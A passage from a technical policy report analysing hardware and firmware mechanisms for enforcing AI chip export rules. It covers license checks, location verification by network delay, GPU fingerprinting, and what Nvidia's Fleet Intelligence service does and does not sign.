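Petrie estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that deployment within a year was possible in the best case. That timeline looks optimistic for GSP-RM, because Nvidia would have to add the check to every driver branch it maintains, for each operating system, and then stop GPUs from accepting years of earlier releases.

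### Proposals since 2024

Later proposals keep the expiring license but change what it measures and what happens when it runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests licenses that cover a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip would shut down or run at reduced capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, describes a scheme from the research organization RAND in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1 percent of its performance. It also reports RAND's comparison with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that controls access to processor features. Intel's product shows that companies can sell hardware whose functions depend on a license, but enforcing a license is much harder against a smuggler than against a customer who wants to pay for a feature.

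*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using licenses to pause AI development worldwide. According to the paper, firmware versions should be relatively quick to introduce, but well-resourced actors might tamper with them. Petrie (2024) had already acknowledged that a firmware-only design would be open to physical attacks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a hardware design meant to resist such attacks by spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, instead of relying on a single point that an attacker could defeat.

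Each block controls a simple but essential piece of logic, such as a switch that routes data. The block starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random number, which the owner sends to the license issuer. If the block receives a signed license for that number, it increases its allowance, and each operation then reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its piece of logic. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

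Petrie estimates that each block would need 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The public key for checking licenses would be built into the circuit, so no firmware update could change it. A RISC-V processor like those in Nvidia's chips could collect the random numbers and deliver the licenses. It would not need to be trustworthy, because each block checks its own license. In this design, an owner who took over GSP-RM could stop licenses from arriving but could not forge one.

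No existing GPU can gain these blocks through an update. In a 2024 paper, Petrie estimated that a more secure hardware version was two to four years away, and new chips would then need more time to replace old ones. Nvidia has built a service that reports from the host. When it introduced the service in December 2025, Nvidia described it as optional and said that its GPUs have no kill switches (mechanisms for disabling them remotely).

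### Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has previously tried to enforce a usage rule against the owners of its GPUs, for commercial reasons. In early 2021, people were buying gaming GPUs to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and gamers struggled to find any. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that drivers for the new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of processors.

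Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognize. It consists almost entirely of reads and writes at random memory addresses, and memory speed limits how fast it runs (Smith 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*). Games and most other calculations behave differently, and Smith had not seen the throttle affect any other use of the RTX 3060. A rule that allowed people to run AI models but not train them would be harder to enforce, because running and training both consist largely of the same matrix multiplications.

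The limit depended on more than the driver. Nvidia's head of communications, Bryan Del Rizzo, said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the board's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit. About a month later, Nvidia published a beta driver for developers that removed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, telling reporters that it "inadvertently included code used for internal development", but copies had already spread. *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that some miners seemed to need altered board firmware as well, but that the driver alone was enough in the site's own tests.

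Nvidia's own code bypassed the handshake, so the miners who installed this driver did not have to break it. Signature checks would not prevent a similar mistake with GSP-RM. If Nvidia signed and released a development version without the location check, GPUs would accept it as genuine. A remote verifier could refuse attestation reports that listed the faulty release, and Nvidia could raise the minimum version that GPUs accept, if they enforce one. But a GPU would still accept the faulty release if its owner never installed the update that raised the minimum.

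In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Smith reports that their board firmware required driver 466.71 or later, which kept owners from using older drivers that lacked the limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* gives the faulty beta's version as 470.05, so it would have met that requirement. If anything kept the beta from unlocking the new cards, it was something other than the minimum version, which can't exclude a faulty driver with a higher number.

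Developers of mining software later found ways around the revised limit too.

Nvidia did not impose the limit on cards it had already sold, and Tom's Hardware thought that doing so would have caused an uproar. A regulator adding a license check to existing data center GPUs would face the same resistance from customers who had bought them without one.

### Arguments for and against enforcement by the vendor

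Supporters of checks in firmware mainly argue that they could be deployed sooner than checks that need new hardware. GPUs are being smuggled now, and chips with better protection would take years to design and longer to become common. Data center GPUs already have secure boot and attestation, which Nvidia developed for corporate customers and could adapt to enforce a location or usage rule. Supporters also don't expect perfect security. Even if some owners defeated the check, smuggled GPUs would be less reliable and therefore worth less, and inspections and export licenses would continue.

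Petrie also argues that a license check might let manufacturers sell chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. The same regulations and approval process could later be reused for a hardware version.

A firmware update reaches only the GPUs whose owners install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of favorable treatment in future purchases. These incentives should work on a large cloud company but would have little effect on a smuggler, who can't expect warranty service anyway.

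The objection that applies most directly to GSP-RM is that it's too large and too closed to enforce a check reliably, since a flaw anywhere in it might expose the check. Supporters can answer that Nvidia's separation kernel could isolate the check from the rest of the code. Petrie also proposes having independent experts audit and attack the system, and paying a reward to anyone who privately discloses a flaw. A small, separate program with outside reviewers is a good answer to the objection about size, but it would still need a fixed, well-documented interface to the rest of GSP-RM, which Nvidia changes from release to release.

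Nvidia's own objection is broader. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company published in August 2025, rejects any built-in control that could disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since anyone who took them over could disable the GPUs used in medical scanners, air traffic radar and self-driving cars.

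Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The design gave the government a way to read what the chip encrypted. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the design, and Nvidia argues that building in government access also undermined users' confidence.

The comparison fits some designs better than others. A license check doesn't need access to private data, which the Clipper Chip gave the government. An expiring license also doesn't need a remote command to switch a GPU off. A hacker who took over the network could block renewals, but GPUs would keep running until their licenses ran out, and Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licenses that last for days to allow time for repairs. A regulator could also exempt chips for scanners and cars and cover only the data center models used for AI.

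Nvidia's criticism is harder to answer for the keys that sign the licenses. Petrie's security blocks remove the single point of failure inside the chip, but they all still depend on keys held outside it. An attacker who stole these keys could license any chip, and one who destroyed every copy would permanently stop the chips once their licenses expired. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, guarding the keys with special hardware, and requiring several parties to sign together. These measures make such a disaster less likely, but Nvidia is right that a GPU without a license check doesn't have this risk.

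A check that only reports avoids most of this danger. If a location check in GSP-RM signed a report and left the GPU running, a mistake or a stolen key could produce a false report but couldn't stop a hospital's scanner. The regulator would have to enforce the rule by other means, such as an inspection. Reporting therefore places less of a burden than licensing on honest users, and also on smugglers whom inspectors can't reach.

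Nvidia's argument about consent has weakened over time. In its 2025 post, Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, and contrasts it with controls that the user can't remove. But Nvidia intended owners to be unable to remove the mining limit, and it will now require some cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia could reply that buyers knew what they were getting, because it announced the mining limit before the RTX 3060 went on sale and labelled the later cards. That distinction is fair, and it supports putting checks in new products more than adding them to old ones.

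Relying on Nvidia is a problem even for people who want the check. Nvidia would write, sign and fix the code and publish the hashes that verifiers compare against, while also earning money from the customers the rule restricts. Petrie recognizes this conflict of interest and would have regulators, not manufacturers, decide who receives a license. In the firmware design, however, the regulator's public key is in a file that Nvidia signs. Nvidia could release a version with a different key or no check, and the GPU would accept it.

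Other people might try to force such a release. Sophos reports that the criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including driver and firmware code. The group threatened to publish some of it unless Nvidia removed the mining limit through a firmware update. If the check mattered to a government's military plans, Nvidia could expect pressure from more capable groups.

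Any check on an Nvidia GPU depends on Nvidia to some extent, because Nvidia designs the circuits as well as the firmware. However, an auditor can examine samples of a finished chip and expect the others of that design to stay the same, whereas firmware can change with each release. One remedy would be for the GPU to accept new firmware only if an outside reviewer had signed it as well as Nvidia. Nvidia then couldn't remove the check alone, whether by mistake or under pressure. The reviewer would have to examine each release quickly enough to avoid holding up security fixes, and the GPU's secure boot would have to reject all older firmware signed only by Nvidia.

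## Listing what the host can forge, withhold or replay

Even if Nvidia added a usage or location check to GSP-RM, outside reviewers approved it, and secure boot ensured that every GPU ran it unaltered, the check would still depend on the host. Every request from a regulator and every response from the GPU passes through the owner's computer, so the owner can change these messages, withhold them or replay old ones.

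### Challenges, signatures, counters and deadlines

Designers have four main defenses against this:

- A fresh random challenge is a number that nobody could have predicted, so an answer that contains it must be newer than the challenge.
- A signature made on the GPU shows which chip produced an answer and exposes any later change to it.
- A counter that only goes up exposes messages that arrive twice or out of order.
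- A deadline after which the GPU stops makes it costly for the owner to block messages.

A regulator would usually combine the first two:

1. The regulator's server picks a random number and sends it to the host.
2. The host passes the number to the GPU.
3. The GPU signs the number together with its answer, using a key that the host cannot read.
4. The host sends the signed answer back.
5. The server checks the signature and the number.

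The host relays both the challenge and the answer, but the owner gains nothing by changing either one. Altering the challenge results in an answer with the wrong number, and altering the answer invalidates its signature. Replaying an old answer also fails, because it contains the number from an earlier challenge.

The random number has to be long enough that it never repeats. Petrie proposes 128 bits for licenses and imagines a million chips, each with 1,000 security blocks that renew twice a day for five years. That comes to about 3.65 trillion numbers, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie's own total is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but the difference has no practical effect.)

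For licenses, the GPU picks the number and the regulator signs the reply, because the GPU has to check that the reply is fresh. The GPU therefore needs a source of random numbers that the owner can't predict or reset. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for security processors attached to AI chips, lists such a source and a reliable clock among its requirements.

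### Clock time

A GPU can enforce a license's expiry date only if it has a reliable source for the current date. If GSP-RM takes the date from the host, the owner can set the computer's clock back and keep using the license after it expires.

A time server could instead sign the current time together with a random number from the GPU. The owner then couldn't reuse an old reply, but could still delay a new one. If the server signed its reply at noon and the host delivered it at six, the GPU's clock would be six hours slow. The GPU can limit this error by counting its own clock cycles while it waits and rejecting any reply that takes longer than, say, a minute.

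After that, the GPU has to keep time itself. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how trustworthy digital clocks are, describes counters that never run backward and keep a fixed rate even when the chip changes speed. It also notes that attackers can still manipulate counters on older hardware and on systems that support virtual machines. A counter without a battery stops when the power goes off, so the GPU would need to request the time again at each start.

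Licenses in Petrie's firmware design count clock cycles, so they don't rely on dates. If the owner halved the clock speed, the example license would last 13.6 days instead of 6.8, but the GPU would run the same number of cycles, so the owner would gain no extra computing. Counting cycles therefore suits a limit on use better than a rule that requires a daily location report.

### Network address

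Databases map IP addresses to countries and cities. The GPU would have to get its public IP address from the host, which could supply a false one. If GSP-RM signed that address, the signature would only show that the GPU had received it. A regulator's server can check the address a connection comes from, but the owner can route the connection through a computer in the permitted country.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers methods that infer location from network addresses, Wi-Fi or cell towers insecure against a determined owner. It cites a researcher who fooled a system of this general kind for less than $120. Researchers have also falsified GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and GPS reception inside a data center is unreliable.

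An unsigned proposal, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using Galileo, Europe's satellite system, which can authenticate its signals. This would expose forged signals, but an owner might still replay or relay genuine ones. IAPS warns that even encrypted satellite signals may be open to replay, depending on the implementation.

An address can still help catch careless owners. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network of rented computers in which each machine must always send its attestation requests from the same address. This makes it harder to copy a machine's encrypted disk and start it elsewhere. An owner could probably still meet this requirement by relaying traffic through the original address.

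### Network delay

Timing is a better basis for a location check because physics limits what the owner can do. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a challenge and receives the answer *T* milliseconds later, the signals have traveled at most 200*T* km in total. Half of that was the outward trip, so the distance *d* to the responder is limited:

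*d* ≤ (200 km/ms × *T*) ÷ 2 = 100 km/ms × *T*

A round trip of 1 ms puts the responder within 100 km, and 10 ms within 1,000 km. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a server would have to use 150 km for each millisecond of *T* to allow for a private radio link. IAPS considers this stricter test but expects honest chips to fail it often, perhaps more than half the time, because ordinary internet traffic is much slower.

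The host can delay an answer to make the GPU seem farther away, but it can't make the GPU seem nearer, because no signal can arrive sooner than physics allows. A quick answer is therefore evidence that the responder is close, but a slow one doesn't show where the responder is. For this reason, IAPS proposes a hard limit on response time. If an answer takes longer, the regulator can't rule out that the chip is in a forbidden country.

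The time limit has to be very short near a border. In IAPS's example, a company registers a chip in Gdansk, Poland, and runs it in Kaliningrad, Russia, about 100 km away. A server in Gdansk would need an answer in less than 1 ms to exclude Kaliningrad. An honest owner in Gdansk could miss that limit if the local network sent traffic on a detour.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an owner can also make a chip appear to be somewhere else by using private fiber to reduce response times. This is consistent with the bound because the warning applies to systems that estimate distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, which is well below the physical limit. The unsigned proposal, for example, fits a curve to measured delays so that about 95 percent of observations fall within it.

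Suppose a round trip to a GPU 500 km away takes 10 ms over ordinary connections but only 6 ms over the owner's private line. A server that assumed ordinary speeds would place the GPU 300 km away. The physical bound would be 600 km, which is still correct because the GPU is within that distance. Private lines are also affordable. IAPS roughly estimates that one fiber from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month.

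Extra delay can also mislead a system that calculates a single most likely location. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which attackers shifted the estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. If each server instead draws a circle from the physical bound, any delay the owner adds only makes the circles larger, so the responder's true position stays inside all of them.

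Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, applied this kind of bound to rented GPUs. They got responses from 169 measurement points around the world for a machine with a B200, a Blackwell GPU. The round trip to the nearest point took 0.79 ms, which means the machine was at most 79 km away from it. After discarding one physically impossible result, they placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations they tested. For an older V100, the nearest useful measurement point could only narrow the distance to 298 km, so a regulator would need servers close to the places it wants to check.

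But these measurements timed a network port on the host, and the bound applies to whatever sends the answer. If host software can answer, an owner can leave an ordinary computer near the regulator's server and move the GPU to another country.

To locate the GPU itself, the server has to time an answer that only the GPU can produce. A computer near the server would then have to forward the challenge to the distant GPU and wait for the signature, so *T* would include the whole journey. According to the unsigned proposal, most GPUs can't run the network protocol themselves, so the host's processor would run it but could only relay messages that the GPU has signed.

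Signing takes time too. If a GPU needs 3 ms to sign and the server makes no allowance for this, the bound remains valid, but the GPU seems up to 300 km farther away than it is. If the server subtracts 5 ms to leave a margin, the owner gains 2 ms and can keep the GPU up to 200 km beyond the calculated bound. A designer could reduce the problem by having the GPU first return a short value, calculated quickly from the challenge and a secret, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

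### Server identity

The GPU could also do the timing itself by contacting servers at known locations. But in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip security company Rambus explains that a private data center can impersonate every server the chip tries to reach, making a chip anywhere in the world appear to be 5 ms from a Google server.

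Best's solution is to authenticate the network traffic. GSP-RM could contain the public keys of the real servers, and Nvidia's signature on the firmware would keep the owner from replacing them. The GPU would send each server a random number and accept only a reply with that server's signature.

Timing the round trip on the GPU would also be unreliable if the owner found a way to slow the GPU's timer. At half speed, a 10 ms round trip would register as 5 ms, and the calculated maximum distance would fall from 1,000 km to 500 km, making the GPU seem nearer than it was. Timing on the regulator's servers is safer. Impersonating a server would then achieve nothing, because the regulator would use only its own servers' measurements.

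An owner could still attack the real servers. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers shifted the calculated location by about 700 km. Servers close to a hostile country would give the best measurements but also be the easiest for its agents to reach. The unsigned proposal would combine measurements in a way that tolerates some compromised servers, though this fails if the attacker controls enough of them.

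### Telemetry and version strings

The host can secretly alter the power and activity readings that a regulator might want, but changes would be detectable if GSP-RM included each reading in a signed response to a challenge.

The owner would still decide what the GPU was doing when the challenge arrived. If the regulator took one activity reading a day, the owner could leave the GPU idle for that minute. A running total would be better, such as the number of clock cycles the GPU had spent working since the previous report. The total would have to survive a restart, or the owner could reset it by turning off the power.

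Accurate readings can also give a false picture. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that owners could disguise AI training with irrelevant calculations or split it among several data centers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends comparing several independent measurements, and says power use is hard to falsify without physical changes. But it warns that readings may be easier to falsify if they come from a server's management module, which is off the machine's main data path. Readings from a sensor inside the GPU would therefore be better evidence than those from a power meter elsewhere in the server.

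Version strings are simpler to deal with, because a regulator can ignore them and use the firmware hashes in the GPU's attestation report. The report also includes a driver version, but this doesn't show that the host driver is genuine, because an owner can edit the driver, keep its version number and run it with the same signed firmware.

### The order and repetition of messages

The owner can reorder, repeat or leave out messages in the queues that connect the host to GSP-RM. For example, if GSP-RM accepted the same license-renewal command twice, the owner could resend it to renew the license again.

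Nvidia already uses counters to prevent replay in confidential computing mode. According to Gu and colleagues, the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU keep separate counters for each channel and advance them with every encrypted message. An old message fails its integrity check because it was encrypted with an earlier counter value. But an owner who runs the virtual machine holds the keys and could encrypt the old command again with the current value.

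A counter or random number restrains the owner only if it is part of something the owner can't sign, such as a numbered license signed by the regulator.

Stored records also need protection against replay. A GPU could keep a signed list of used licenses in ordinary memory, but Petrie points out that a signature doesn't stop the owner from saving a copy, using a license and then restoring the old list, whose signature is still valid. Petrie's design avoids this with fuses or a fresh request at each start.

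The owner can still send valid commands in an unexpected order or omit some of them. Reviewers would need to confirm that no such sequence extends a license or skips part of the check.

### Silence

A host can withhold a message even if it is signed. If a GPU doesn't answer, a regulator can't immediately tell whether the owner has hidden it, the network has failed or the GPU has broken.

An owner could pass off some smuggled GPUs as ordinary failures. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at a US computing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year, and could falsely report a similar number as broken without attracting much attention. A regulator could make this harder by asking owners to hand in failed GPUs.

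GPUs in transit or in a warehouse can't answer either. Avellar and Grunewald note that timing checks would therefore miss any GPU diverted before it is installed. A regulator could set a deadline for each exported GPU's first answer, but a smuggler would have until then to move it.

Petrie recommends a dead man's switch, which would stop the GPU unless it received a new license before each deadline. A command to stop would be less reliable, because an owner can block it by disconnecting the chip from the internet and shielding it from radio signals. With a deadline, the owner has a reason not to block messages, because doing so would also block the next license.

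The GPU has to measure the time until the deadline itself, since a deadline based on the host's clock would be easy to postpone.

### Refusal to update

An owner can avoid a new version of GSP-RM by continuing to load an old, validly signed one. Attestation would reveal this, and a regulator could then refuse to renew the license of any GPU that hadn't loaded a current version. The GPU would stop working at its next deadline unless the owner updated it.

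This works only if the old version already enforces a deadline. A GPU whose firmware predates licensing doesn't need a license, so refusing to issue one has no effect. For new GPUs, Petrie proposes that the manufacturer install the check and raise the minimum firmware version at the factory. GPUs already sold would need a first update, which their owners might refuse.

Even a minimum firmware version set at the factory depends on how well the chip protects it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100 appears to have rollback protection, but that this protection is probably not secure enough, so new chips may be necessary.

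### Which GPU answers

An owner with 100 registered GPUs might move 50 abroad and use the other 50 to answer for all 100. Something similar has allegedly happened with physical inspections. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working copies of servers, with serial-number stickers, to replace equipment already sent to China.

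The electronic version is a relay attack, in which an attacker passes off valid evidence from one machine as evidence about another. To prevent it, the regulator has to choose which GPU must answer, which it can do by sending each challenge to a particular GPU and checking the signature against that GPU's certificate. The 50 remaining GPUs could then sign only for themselves, not for the smuggled ones. The regulator also needs a registry of the GPUs each owner should have, or the owner could leave the smuggled ones out.

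Several recent designs also tie a signed answer to the rest of the machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two protected programs can derive the same key only if they run on the same computer, so an answer from another computer fails the check. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links the attestation of a protected virtual machine to evidence from a security chip in the server. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* places the GPU's report inside a statement that the host's Intel processor signs.

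These methods make it harder to combine evidence from different machines, but an owner can still move a whole machine. Rezabek and colleagues want to show customers that a machine is in a trusted data center, where nobody will tamper with it physically, but under a location rule the data center's operator may be the one smuggling the machine.

All of this assumes the signing key stays inside the GPU. An owner who extracted it could put it in a decoy at the registered address and move the real GPU abroad. The decoy would answer every challenge correctly and on time.

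### Identifying a GPU without a stored key

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying GPUs by their physical differences instead. Manufacturing leaves small differences between GPUs of the same model, and these affect the timing of events inside them.

Their program runs on all the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units. The multiprocessors race to read a shared counter and increase it by one. Each records the number it reads, so the numbers show the order in which they reached it. That order varies from one GPU to another, and the program repeats the race many times to build a fingerprint.

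The server sends a seed, a number that determines which part of each multiprocessor joins a race and how long it waits first. A different seed gives a different fingerprint, so the owner can't save one fingerprint and replay it. Before a GPU is sold, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. Later the server would send one it had never used and compare the result with the record.

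Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs from a cloud service and ran the program 10 times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They treated 8 of every 10 runs as the manufacturer's record and used the other 2 as tests. For each test run, they found the most similar fingerprint in the record, which came from the correct GPU 98.8 percent of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, they identified the correct GPU every time.

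This result is promising, particularly because all the GPUs were the same model. Alpay and Alpay also built a fingerprint from the delays between multiprocessors and memory, and found that it stayed stable during six hours of heavy use. But they compared different models, so they relied on earlier research for the claim that such fingerprints can distinguish GPUs of the same model.

Finding the best match among 24 GPUs is much easier than recognizing one among hundreds of thousands, or rejecting one that isn't in the record. Tee and Happel call for larger tests, and for tests of whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes. It is also uncertain whether an owner could simulate a GPU well enough to predict its answers.

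Recording the fingerprints would take a while. With one new seed a day for five years and 8 recorded runs for each, a manufacturer would need almost 12 hours per GPU:

1,825 seeds × 8 runs × 2.9 seconds ≈ 42,300 seconds ≈ 11.8 hours

The 2.9 seconds that each run takes are a bigger problem for measuring distance. To calculate the delay on the network, the server has to subtract the time that the GPU spent on the program. If it knows that time only to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is large:

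1% × 2.9 seconds = 29 ms

29 ms × 100 km/ms = 2,900 km

That is more than the distance from Tokyo to Beijing. To reduce the slack to 100 km, the server would need a figure for the running time that is accurate to within 1 ms, or about 0.03 percent. Tee and Happel note that an owner could also gain time by running the GPU at a higher clock speed or by making the program more efficient. Alpay and Alpay's measurement of a whole GPU takes about 2.5 seconds, so it would have much the same problem.

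A single answer has to establish both the GPU's identity and its distance. If a regulator used a quick signed answer to measure distance and a separate fingerprint to confirm identity, an owner who had extracted the key could let a decoy give the quick answer while the real GPU produced the fingerprint abroad. For now, a fingerprint can help to show which GPU answered, but it gives only a very rough limit on where that GPU is.

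### What the owner can still forge

In the table, "breaking the chip" means extracting its key, altering its circuits or exploiting a flaw in its signed code. The middle column assumes that GSP-RM signs its answer to a fresh challenge.

| Item | Forgeable if only host code reports | Forgeable if GSP-RM signs | Not forgeable without breaking the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Yes | Yes, if the date comes from the host | A count of the GPU's own cycles, if the owner can't alter the counter |
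| Network address | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Network delay | Yes. A nearby computer can answer for the GPU | Only upward, so the GPU seems farther away | The maximum distance to the GPU, if a trusted server does the timing |
| Server identity | Yes | Yes, unless GSP-RM checks the server's signature | The rejection of servers without an approved key |
| Telemetry | Yes | Not the reading, but the owner chooses the workload | Readings from sensors inside the chip |
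| Version strings | Yes | Only the host driver's version | Hashes of the firmware that the GPU loaded |
| Order and repetition | Yes | The order of commands, unless GSP-RM enforces one | The freshness of a signed answer |
| Silence | The owner can withhold any report | The owner can withhold any report | A deadline that stops the GPU |
| Refusal to update | The owner can refuse and hide it | The owner can refuse but not hide it in a signed report | A minimum version, if the GPU enforces one |
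| Which GPU answers | Yes | The owner can offer another GPU, but not under the first one's identity | The identity of the GPU that signed |

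## Assessing Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence location service

Nvidia already offers a service called Fleet Intelligence that can report where its GPUs are, and it plans to require some customers to use it. The service has two parts, a program called the agent that runs on the host and a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the agent's manuals and source code, so an evaluator can work out which of the agent's reports the GPU signs and which come only from the operator's software. The operator is the company that runs the GPUs, and it has all the owner's powers over the host.

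### From optional tool to requirement

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as a tool operators could use to keep large numbers of GPUs healthy by spotting overheating, wasted power and failing parts. Nvidia called it "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and said that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology. The dashboard would group machines into "compute zones" by physical or cloud location. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that this could indicate which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that optional software might do little to stop smugglers.

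The service became generally available in 2026 and is free to GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) dates Nvidia's launch post to May. The requirement Nvidia announced on 30 November applies to neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Nvidia says its customers can use the service's data for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

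Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no total for comparison, so outsiders can't tell what share of its GPUs the service covers. Nvidia also didn't say how many of the covered GPUs are recent enough to provide signed evidence.

The announcement included no start date, list of GPU models, or penalty for companies that refuse. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, so it can't stop a GPU. Any penalty would have to come from outside the software, such as Nvidia declining to sell a company more GPUs. Some companies may adopt the tool willingly. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt it if it helped customers get approval to buy GPUs.

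### How the data reaches Nvidia

Nvidia's *Usage* and Nvidia's *Configuration*, two parts of the agent's manual, together with Nvidia's launch post, describe a process with these steps:

1. The operator installs the agent with administrator rights and enrolls it, using a token from Nvidia's website. The agent saves its credentials and the addresses of Nvidia's servers on the host.
2. Every minute by default, the agent collects readings such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends them to Nvidia.
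3. Once a day by default, the agent requests signed evidence from each GPU that the service can attest. The evidence includes a nonce, a fresh number that the agent gets from Nvidia's server.
4. Nvidia's attestation service compares the evidence with the values it expects for that firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.
5. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download reports.

According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the readings in step 2 go from the GPU to the driver, then to Nvidia's management library, then to a monitoring program called Data Center GPU Manager, and finally to the agent. All four programs run on the host, where the operator can change any of them.

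The signed evidence also passes through the host, but any change to it would invalidate the signature. According to pkg.go.dev's *attestation* (2026), which documents version 1.2.1 of the agent's code from April 2026, the agent records each GPU's architecture, certificate, evidence, nonce, driver version and VBIOS version, and whether attestation succeeded. The last entry is only the host's own report, so Nvidia's verdict in step 4 determines whether the GPU passed.

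In that version, the agent exports the evidence together with its other data. pkg.go.dev's *collector* (2026) lists the machine's description, readings, recent events and attestation data as parts of one record. The GPU's signature covers only the evidence, though an auditor could easily assume that it covers the whole record.

| Item | Where it comes from | Does the GPU sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's identity | A key inside the chip and its certificate | Yes, on Blackwell and later |
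| Hashes of the GPU's firmware | The GPU's evidence | Yes, on Blackwell and later |
| Nonce | Nvidia's server, by way of the host | Yes, on Blackwell and later |
| Temperature, power, utilization and errors | The driver and monitoring software | No |
| Machine name, machine ID and operating system | The host | No |
| Time of the report | The agent | No |
| Compute zone | The operator | No |
| Public network address | The host's internet connection | No |
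| Location shown by the service | Nvidia has not explained | Nothing published suggests that it does |

The signature also doesn't cover the agent. Nvidia published the agent's source code so that customers could check what data it collects. But an operator can edit that code and run the altered version, and the GPU's evidence would look the same.

### GPUs without signed evidence

According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, attestation for Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and only outside confidential computing mode. The service monitors Hopper GPUs without attestation. The agent's start-up check also accepts the older Ampere and Ada generations, though Nvidia's launch post doesn't list them as supported.

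The restriction on Hopper is a little surprising, because an H100 can sign an attestation report. Nvidia's *Groups*, part of the documentation for its attestation software, describes tools that collect evidence from GPUs "starting in the Hopper generation". Nvidia doesn't give a reason for the restriction, but it may be that Fleet Intelligence collects evidence in normal mode, whereas the H100 reports that Gu and colleagues studied came from a GPU in confidential computing mode.

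Everything Nvidia receives about an H100 or H200 through this service comes from host software. An altered agent could report a GPU that isn't there, so the record doesn't prove that the GPU exists. A neocloud with mostly Hopper GPUs could therefore meet the new requirement using only evidence that its own software could have made up.

The other restriction affects neoclouds that sell confidential computing. Their customers want the GPU in the mode that hides data from the operator, but the service can't attest a GPU in that mode. Nvidia would have to extend attestation to these machines or accept weaker evidence from them.

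Even on a Blackwell GPU in normal mode, the operator can turn attestation off with a setting in a text file, or change how often it runs. The operator can also unenroll the machine, after which the agent sends Nvidia nothing. These are ordinary features of monitoring software, and a company retiring a server needs them. For an export audit, though, Nvidia would need a rule about how long a GPU can go without reporting before someone investigates, and the rule would have to allow for GPUs that had failed.

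### Where the reported location comes from

The service stores locations. According to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, version 1.9 renamed the field "geoLocation" to "location" and "computeZoneGeoLocation" to "computeZoneLocation". It also renamed the "integrity check" to "verification check". Nvidia says it made these changes for clarity, so the check's new name isn't evidence that it now covers location.

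Nvidia's instructions for installing, configuring and using the agent don't explain how the service determines a location. The published material suggests three possible sources, and the service could combine them.

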